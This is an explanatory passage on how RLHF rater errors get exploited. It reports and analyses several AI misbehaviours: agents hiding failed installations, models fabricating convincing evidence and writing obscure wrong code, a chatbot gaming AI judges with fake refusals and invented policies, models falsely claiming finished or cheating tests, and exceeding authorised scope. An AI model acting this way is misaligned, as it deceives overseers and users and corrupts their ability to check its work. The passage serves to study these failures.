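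When a question has a correct answer, real expertise can help, but a rater's claim to expertise may mean little. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other online workers and 80.8% for local students with expertise in English. The self-described experts probably did no better than other online workers because the recruitment site's description of expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some pairs of answers to maths and coding questions were hard for non-specialists to judge.

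Experts also disagree more often on difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how specialists and attentive non-specialists classified texts. Specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models also agreed on, but only 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed on. Agreement among non-specialists fell similarly.

Emotional support involves both correctness and taste. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked people to assess a chatbot's replies to posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. One task was to spot replies that endorsed the writer's own view of events, for example by agreeing that somebody else was to blame. Two clinically trained raters both found 30 instances, of which a majority of lay raters found only 18. The task was also hard for the clinically trained raters,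 whose agreement on endorsement was only 0.40.

The lay raters also rated the replies' helpfulness, which is closer to a matter of taste. On a scale from 0 to 4, replies in the style of a friend averaged 2.87 and those in the style of a therapist averaged 2.78, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more often. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn almost nothing about endorsement. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate.

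Some expert disagreements have no correct resolution. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores could produce a compromise that none of them would endorse.

### Tired and inconsistent raters

The same rater may also give different labels at different times. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines records of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 simple images. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but one person, whom the researchers picked out as an extreme case, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. In later batches they agreed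 less and gave longer runs of identical labels, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

The design of the task also affects the labels. According to *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), people labelled about six percentage points fewer tweets as offensive when they had to judge offensive language and hate speech together. What counts as offensive depends partly on values, so neither design necessarily gives the correct figure.

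*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in two datasets of ratings. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. These errors did not cancel out, because the less consistent raters scored prompts an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the researchers have not shown that removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

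People may not remember which answer they preferred. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In some cases, the page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for qualities it did not have. This suggests that many of their original choices were weakly held, though it doesn't prove that those choices were wrong.

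Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who do distressing work may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. They have no direct evidence of this in preference data, but they calculate the effect it would have. If a fifth of the labels came from raters whose chance of choosing the comforting reply had risen by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that reply would rise by 3 points. An even split would become 53% to 47%, giving the comforting reply a reward lead of 0.12.

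Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove that lead, and the lead might be hard to measure even with many raters. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, and the judgements of people in the same group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

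## How training exploits what raters miss

A reward model's mistakes do more harm once a developer trains a chatbot to score well on it. Suppose one draft in a hundred is wrong but looks better to raters than any correct draft. A rater who reads a few random drafts will probably not see one. But if the chatbot writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a wrong one 63% of the time, or 99% of the time with 500 drafts. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more common.

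### Scoring well by looking good

Lang and colleagues model a rater who doesn't see everything the system did. She assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened and judges the output by her believed return, which is the average return across these possibilities, weighted by those probabilities.

In the headache example, the chatbot tells the man that it has checked a painkiller against his regular medicines. The reply is worth 5 if the check succeeded and −5 if it failed. A rater who sees only the reply, and thinks such checks succeed 80% of the time, has a believed return of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. If checks really do succeed 80% of the time, she undervalues the reply by 2 in the 80% of cases where the check succeeded and overvalues it by 8 in the other 20%, so she is right on average.

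However, her believed return is 3 whether or not the chatbot checked anything. If the chatbot stopped checking but kept claiming that it had checked, it would lose no reward in training, although its replies would now be worth −5. Training can therefore make a rater's beliefs wrong even if they were right when she started.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error:

overestimation error = believed return − true return, or zero if that is negative

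underestimation error = true return − believed return, or zero if that is negative

Averaging over everything a policy does gives

apparent value = true value + average overestimation error − average underestimation error

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the truly best one and identify two ways it can fail. In deceptive inflation, the selected policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the best policy. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but informing the rater can take too much time or effort away from the task. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what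 to do next.

Their theorem covers cases where the selected policy is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best to raters. In these cases, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows directly from the formula above. The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the truly optimal policy but a lower true value, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger than the optimal policy's. It therefore shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation, overjustification if it has less underestimation, and at least one of these must hold.

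The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Deceptive inflation depends only on how a policy's outputs affect the rater's estimates, so the theorem does not assume that the system intends to mislead anyone. The paper points out that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

Lang and colleagues wrote the theorem for raters who can't see everything, but the algebra does not depend on why the rater is wrong. If she reads a false proof in full and believes it, she still overestimates its return, and training will still favour it.

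### An installation that fails silently

The researchers illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software and leaves a log for the rater to read. It first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden errors.

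Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failed installation, for a return of −5. She therefore estimates the return at −2. If the log showed an error message, she would know the return was −4, so she prefers the log that doesn't mention CUDA.

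| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent should report its errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. Each hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values it at −2, which is 3 too high. Half of the attempts fail, so the rater overestimates the policy's average value by 1.5, putting it at 4.5 when the true average is 3.

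A moderately suspicious rater still rates a silent log above an honest error message, unless she thinks the chance that the silent log conceals a failure is greater than five in six. At 80%, she values the silent log at −3.8, slightly better than the −4 she gives the error message.

A very suspicious rater causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure when it reports nothing will value stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. Trying to install CUDA and reporting errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects that policy. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because an error message at least proves that it hid nothing.

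Whenever the agent should stop but CUDA has some chance of installing, stopping never looks best to the rater, however suspicious the rater is. If the agent tries to install CUDA anyway and hides its errors, a failed attempt looks exactly like stopping, and the occasional success looks better.

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. This time the log shows only errors by default. A verbose setting also logs successes, but it fills the log with text the user does not want. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose one is worth 4 and a failure is worth −1.

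The next table assumes that NumPy installs correctly half the time. When the log is silent, the trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded, and the suspicious rater thinks there is a 10% chance.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value to a trusting rater | Apparent value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
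| Tries to install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries to install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting rater trains the agent to skip installing NumPy and take credit for installing it, while the suspicious rater trains it to clutter the log to prove that it did the work. The learned behavior switches when the rater puts the chance of a quiet success at 30%. Installing NumPy quietly is actually best, but it never looks best to a rater, because stopping without installing it leaves the same silent log with no risk of an error message.

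Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of simulated raters with different levels of trust. The resulting agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first example and almost exactly in the second.

The examples assume that the rater's beliefs never change. If she knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the agent's apparent value would equal its true value. In the first case above, the trained agent hides every failure, so a silent log now always means a hidden failure. A rater who realised this would value the silent log at −5, below an error message, and further training would favour reporting errors. But she would need to see some of the hidden failures to realise this. Otherwise, the developer would have to know her beliefs and correct for them.

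### People judging answers and programs

Whether anything like this happens with human raters depends on how easily a model can find outputs that fool them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure how often raters were wrong before and after RLHF.

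In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. Raters had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program.

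The raters were more careful and better qualified than many who label data for chatbots. The 35 people who judged answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 who judged programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The researchers had removed candidates who cheated, were careless or tended to agree blindly with the model, and they paid more for correct judgements.

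The researchers used two rewards for question answering. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other came from a general reward model trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This imitated raters fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with their judgements, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another.

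RLHF raised the share of outputs that raters approved, but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how the raters' judgements changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
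| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. Raters also seemed to try at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

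### Fixing errors or disguising them

The share of wrong answers that raters approve can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers out of 100, and raters catch 30 of them and approve the other 20. If training corrects 15 of the errors that raters would have caught, 35 wrong answers remain, and raters still approve 20. The share they approve has risen from 40% to 57%.

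In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training on human approval to leave errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that do safety research, but the same would apply to other work that people judge badly. Training would have this effect even if it only corrected the visible errors. It could also turn visible errors into hidden ones, which would be worse.

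Raters approved a larger share of the model's wrong outputs after RLHF. Wen and colleagues calculated this share using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a model that fixed its obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. Their results point to the worse explanation, that raters were more willing to accept a wrong answer to the same problem after training.

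The outputs help to explain why. When answering questions, the original model often made up irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then the other. After RLHF, it made up more convincing evidence and stuck to its conclusion. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

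The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters therefore relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was laid out clearly enough for the rater to find the mistake.

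The researchers had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which makes the programming result less surprising. But the model had learned to write programs that passed the kind of test people tend to write, including tests that raters wrote during the study and that the model had never seen.

### What the accurate reward changed

To test whether the flawed rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues trained the same models again and rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate. Raters' approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs they approved increased much less than with the flawed rewards. With programs, raters also became more confident and better at judging when they were right.

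This control is more informative for programming than for questions. For questions, the accurate reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did not encourage better arguments. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. A model could well learn to argue persuasively from any reward that took account of its arguments, even one from raters who were never fooled about the answer. The control does show that the training method could make these models more accurate, so their size alone does not explain the lack of progress with the flawed rewards.

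Model size may still matter in other ways. Giving the right answer might be easier for a larger model than defending a wrong one, so the same rewards would do less harm. But a larger model might also be better at defending wrong answers when it can't produce the right one. The study used only 7-billion-parameter models, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

A more serious objection is that the raters had so little time. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, and the raters had three. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the raters probably lacked time more than ability. With an hour for each question, they might have resisted most of the bad arguments.

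However, the task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people with no time limit, and it led to a larger increase in error on questions (15.6 points) than the general one did (7.4 points). Unhurried labels therefore did not prevent the problem, though the reward model may have fitted them poorly. Time pressure is common in practice. Wen and colleagues note that people who rate chatbots online may spend only about a minute on each judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes errors made under time pressure as one way that training passes people's limitations on to AI systems, and argues that people are becoming the weak link in oversight as outputs grow longer and more complex.

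The study also fixed the rewards before training began. A developer can instead collect new labels as the model changes, which closed loopholes in the Atari experiments. But if raters approve 65% or 70% of a model's wrong answers, their new labels would mostly reinforce those answers.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs from a model's internal activity. On their own models, which nobody had trained to mislead, the method did little better than guessing. The same method had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs.

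### Chatbots that fool AI judges

Many developers now use language models to score outputs during training. An AI judge can easily read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but it can also miss things. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained to earn high scores from these judges.

In one experiment, researchers treated the scores given by a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to predict these scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained chatbots to get high scores from a small judge and checked the results with the large model.

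The judges that answered immediately were easy to exploit. Most of the chatbots eventually got the highest possible score from the small judge, but their scores from the large judge rose at first and then fell. Increasing the small judge's size delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot did not prevent it either.

When the small judges reasoned first, the chatbots' scores from both judges rose, but the researchers read the answers and found that at least one chatbot was exploiting the judges. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, this chatbot refused, saying that platform policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its answer, a note praising the refusal, and the text of a made-up policy that banned what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected 100 of this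 chatbot's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

The large judge kept rewarding this behaviour even though its instructions already warned against similar tricks, and the researchers rewrote those instructions several times without success. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares pairs of answers. The chatbot, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts, but a second chatbot, trained with a judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one, used similar tricks to reach 86.2% on the same prompts. Chatbots built from two other models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the strategy does not always transfer.

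A small judge's agreement with the large judge on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 85.9. Yet only the chatbots trained with the second judge continued to get high ratings from the large judge. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria for each question raised its agreement to 89.7, but chatbots still exploited it. A fixed set contains few of the strange answers that a chatbot learns to give during training, so a judge can score well on it even if it cannot recognise them.

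The large judge was also less independent than it seemed, because the small reasoning judges had been trained on its written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers left the reasoning out of that training, the chatbots again found tricks that worked only on the small judges. It seems likely that the small judges had picked up some of the large judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and that the chatbots found them. A developer who checks one AI judge with another therefore needs some reason to think they make different mistakes.

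Anyone who read the refusal to write an essay would have seen that it was useless, so checking a small sample of outputs by hand would catch this kind of failure. Such checks would be much less effective against the persuasive arguments in Wen and colleagues' study, which fooled people who were trying to find errors.

### False reports of finished work

Some newer and far more capable models claim to have finished impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from developers' 2026 reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. The two percentages measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, ran the GPT-5.5 test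 and had found a rate of 7% for the previous model, GPT-5.4.

Lang and colleagues' model would lead us to expect false reports of success when raters do not check the work. If a rater reads only the report, an agent that falsely claims to have finished looks the same as one that has finished, and better than one that admits failure. Training would then favour the false claim, as it favoured the silent log.

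But this could also happen without mistaken raters. Developers often grade coding tasks with automated tests, and a model that learns to cheat those tests has exploited a program rather than a person. Nearly all the training tasks may also have had solutions. Even a perfect grader would then almost never have rewarded a model for saying that a task was impossible, so the model would have had little chance to learn when to say it.

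Bowkis and colleagues note that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch. If raters rewarded false claims in training, they probably did so because they did not run the code or look at the log, rather than because the work was too hard for them to check. In that case, more time or better access to the agent's actions would help.

The jump from 7% to 29% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Training harder against the same careless graders could have caused it, but so could a change in the tasks or in how the model reports its work. The rates may also differ in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that in 22.1% of samples from Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it thought its alignment was being tested, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4.

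The published comparisons of later OpenAI models concern a different fault, which is doing more than the user authorised. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. In OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A model can stay within its authorised limits and still lie about what it has done, so these results do not show whether false claims of completion have become rarer.

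OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the improvements to the model's alignment ranged from its initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If better grading did help, earlier grading had probably rewarded some of the bad behaviour. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and the graders in reinforcement learning may be programs or other models as well as people. To measure how much rater error contributes to models falsely claiming to have finished a task, a developer could train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with raters who read only its reports and once with raters who also check the work.

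## Inferring what raters want from what they believe

Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball while raters watched on video. Sometimes the hand only stopped in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, so the raters approved and training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The raters had wanted the hand to grasp the ball. If the developer had known what they believed they saw, she could have interpreted their approval as approval of grasping.

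This remedy keeps the mistaken feedback but treats it as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. Lang and colleagues worked out how much a developer can learn this way.

### The belief matrix

A history is everything the robot did and everything that followed, and a return function gives the total reward for each possible history. Suppose there are three histories: the robot's hand grasps the ball, stops in front of it, or visibly misses it. The first two look the same on video. A belief matrix has a row for each thing the rater might see and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability she assigns to that column's history when she sees what that row describes.

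| What the rater sees | Grasped | Stopped in front | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand seems to hold the ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The hand misses the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a grasp is worth 2 and the other histories are worth 0, her believed return is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for the first video and 0 for the second. With B for the matrix and G for the return function, the believed returns are the product B·G, and the usual formula becomes

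P(video 1 preferred to video 2) = logistic((B·G)(video 1) − (B·G)(video 2))

She therefore picks the first video 86% of the time. Standard RLHF does not account for B and assigns 1.8 to whatever produced the first video, so stopping in front of the ball is rewarded as much as grasping it. A developer who knows B instead looks for a return function that, given B, would produce the rater's believed returns.

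### What the feedback leaves open

Several return functions may do so. Let g, h and m be the returns for grasping, stopping in front and missing. Unlimited comparisons of the two videos tell the developer only that

0.9g + 0.1h − m = 1.8

The true values, 2, 0 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 0, 18 and 0. The second set describes a rater who wants the hand in front of the ball and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is. The two raters would make the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them, and a robot trained on the second set would never grasp anything.

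Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that a return function fits all of the rater's choices exactly when it equals

G + G′ + a constant

where G′ is a change that meets two conditions. It must leave every believed return as it was, so that B·G′ = 0, and some reward function must be able to produce it. The constant does no harm. If the only G′ that meets both conditions is zero, the ambiguity vanishes and the developer can recover what the rater wants.

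The second condition can determine whether the developer can infer what the rater wants. Suppose the developer knows that the reward depends only on whether the hand is holding the ball. Stopping in front and missing must then be worth the same, so h = m and the equation becomes 0.9(g − m) = 1.8. A grasp is therefore worth 2 more than any other outcome, although the rater still cannot tell a grasp from a near miss.

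The ambiguity also disappears in the NumPy example, where the log shows nothing whether the agent succeeded quietly or never tried. The rater's other choices show how much stopping is worth. If stopping is worth 0, and a rater who thinks success is 90% likely has a believed return of 4.5, then a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, which is the correct value.

The ambiguity about what the rater values remains in the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The true value of both kinds of success is 11. If the rater thinks them equally likely, the developer can learn from her choices only that their values average 11, and might infer 0 for an ordinary success and 22 for one with the command. An agent trained on those values would hide its errors, even though the developer had described the rater's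 beliefs perfectly. In another example, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tried the method on both installation tasks. They gave the learning algorithm the simulated rater's exact belief matrix and exact choice probabilities.

| Case | Standard RLHF | Using the rater's beliefs | Best behaviour |
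|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, installs half the time | Hides errors | Hides errors | Reports errors |
| CUDA, installs one time in ten | Tries and reports errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, suspicious rater | Installs with verbose logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The method found the best behaviour in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity there could equally have led the agent to a worse behaviour. The NumPy results match the theory's predictions.

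An agent trained this way may look worse to its raters. The suspicious rater in the NumPy example would still prefer the agent that standard RLHF produces. The developer therefore can't use the same raters' preferences to check whether the correction worked.

Nobody knows a real rater's belief matrix exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the matrix causes only a proportionate error in the inferred returns, which limits the loss in the agent's performance. How small the error must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, if the trusting rater thinks success is 90% likely and the developer assumes 85%, the developer will infer that a quiet success is worth 5.3 instead of 5. But if the suspicious rater thinks success is 10% likely and the developer assumes 5%, the inferred value doubles to 10.

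### Beliefs about features

For a realistic task, the matrix would need a probability for every possible history, and it would differ from one rater to the next. People don't hold such detailed beliefs anyway. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct or a story is frightening. They assume that a rater's values attach a reward to each feature:

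true return = sum over features of (true strength × reward)

feedback = sum over features of (strength the rater believes × reward)

The rewards are the same in both lines, and the rater's mistakes affect only the strengths. The remedy therefore also applies to raters who see everything but misunderstand it. If a rater approves a false proof because she thinks it is correct, the developer can attribute her approval to a preference for correct proofs, which was not possible with bootstrapped return.

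In one of their examples, a child named Alice scores four stories. The developer knows that children care about four features and knows how strongly Alice perceives each one.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Solving the four equations for the four unknown rewards gives −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The developer can use these rewards to score stories that Alice has never read.

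Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Without story 3, this model would be incomplete, because none of the other stories is frightening. Prior knowledge can fill such a gap. If the developer knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the remaining three stories would be enough.

A second example concerns security flaws in code. If a rater never notices any, we can't infer from her scores how much she minds them, and a return function that rewards flaws fits her feedback as well as the true one. But she doesn't have to notice every flaw. Suppose she gives 3 to a program whose flaw she misses and −7 to a similar program whose flaw she spots. A flaw must then lower the return by 10, so the first program's true return is also −7. In this model, the second program need not even have a flaw, because her score shows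 how much she dislikes flaws as long as she believes it has one.

The condition is still hard to meet for questions beyond human expertise, where responses may have kinds of faults that no rater suspects. The developer must also know the true strengths, including which programs are flawed and which proofs are correct. This is easier than knowing what raters want only if the developer can get the facts from a source other than the raters.

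### Building a belief model from an AI system

A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a broader model if it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any values the rater might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the rater's feedback. If the broader model is also complete, any rewards within it that fit the feedback give the correct returns. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and often more.

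They illustrate this with a robot hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below and can't see how far up the hand or the button is. She cares only about their positions relative to each other. The developer can use a model that distinguishes every position, as long as it gives the same reward to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of one another. Without that restriction, the model still covers the rater's model, but the ambiguity returns.

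To find a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system such as the ones behind chatbots. Such a system represents its input internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers have often found that they can recover a human concept from these numbers by taking a weighted sum. If that works for every feature a rater cares about, the developer never has to list the features. She would proceed in three steps:

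1. Obtain internal representations that reflect what the rater thinks she is seeing.
2. Fit one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum predicts the rater's feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to a capable system's representation of what really happened, and use the result as the reward for training.

The first step is the most speculative. If the rater's only problem is that she can't see everything, the developer can train the reward model on only what she saw. For the robot hand, the reward model would learn from the video alone and later score the hand's actual position. This is nearly ordinary RLHF, except that the developer withholds the full record during this training, because a reward model trained on it could learn that raters also approve of a hand in front of the ball.

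A rater who lacks expertise is harder to imitate. The developer could instruct or train the system to think like a typical human rater. But systems that give a false answer sometimes still represent the truth internally, so the imitation might affect only their output. On the other hand, Lang and Forré cite a system trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose internal representations also helped to predict brain activity. They also suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the same system. It might share some of the rater's blind spots, but there is no particular reason to expect the two sets to match.

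Using comparisons instead of scores weakens the guarantee. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that every program she sees is secure. Security then adds the same amount to all her scores and cancels out of every comparison, so the developer can't tell how much she values it. Not knowing this becomes harmful in the third step, where some programs really are insecure.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to others. It appears to be still untested.

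### Separating values from errors

So far the developer has had to know what the rater believes. The developer can't infer those beliefs from the same choices used to learn what the rater wants, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. In the robot hand example, a rater who thinks a grasp is 90% likely and values it at 2 has a believed return of 1.8. So does a rater who thinks it is 45% likely and values it at 4, and one who is certain that the hand is only in front of the ball and values that at 1.8.

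Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and may make mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a rater who prefers the answer that tells the man with the headache to rest may want him to recover and wrongly believe that rest will help. She may also want him to go blind and know that resting will lead to that, or she may not care and always pick the answer on the left. Further observation can't show which explanation is correct, because the result holds even if the developer knows what she would do in every situation.

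The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three useless explanations come close to this minimum:

- She wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
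- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given. A system that pursued one of these reward functions would do great harm according to the other. Sensible explanations are probably longer than the useless ones, because they must specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that sensible explanations are longer is informal, while the results about useless and reversed explanations are theorems.

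They answer this by adding what they call normative assumptions, which say what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree that a friend is acting against her own interests. Preference models contain them too. The logistic formula assumes that a rater tends to choose what she thinks is better, which rules out someone who always fails to get what she wants. A known belief matrix rules out a rater who wants the man to go blind, because she should reject rest if she thinks it will cure him. Bootstrapped return depends on an assumption about how a rater's beliefs guide her choices.

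A developer can also ask raters what they think happened. Their answers are still behaviour, so she has to assume they are sincere, but few people would object to that assumption.

The objection therefore rules out learning values from choices alone, but not methods that start from modest assumptions. It matters most where people disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a rater rejects the advice to get care today because she finds it alarmist. If she thinks blindness is impossible, she has made a factual mistake that a doctor can correct. But if she knows the risk and thinks it doesn't justify frightening him, some people would call this a bias and others a reasonable priority. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle. Some changed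 their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who corrects raters' errors has to decide which of their judgements are errors, and she can't determine that from the data alone.

### People who are still learning

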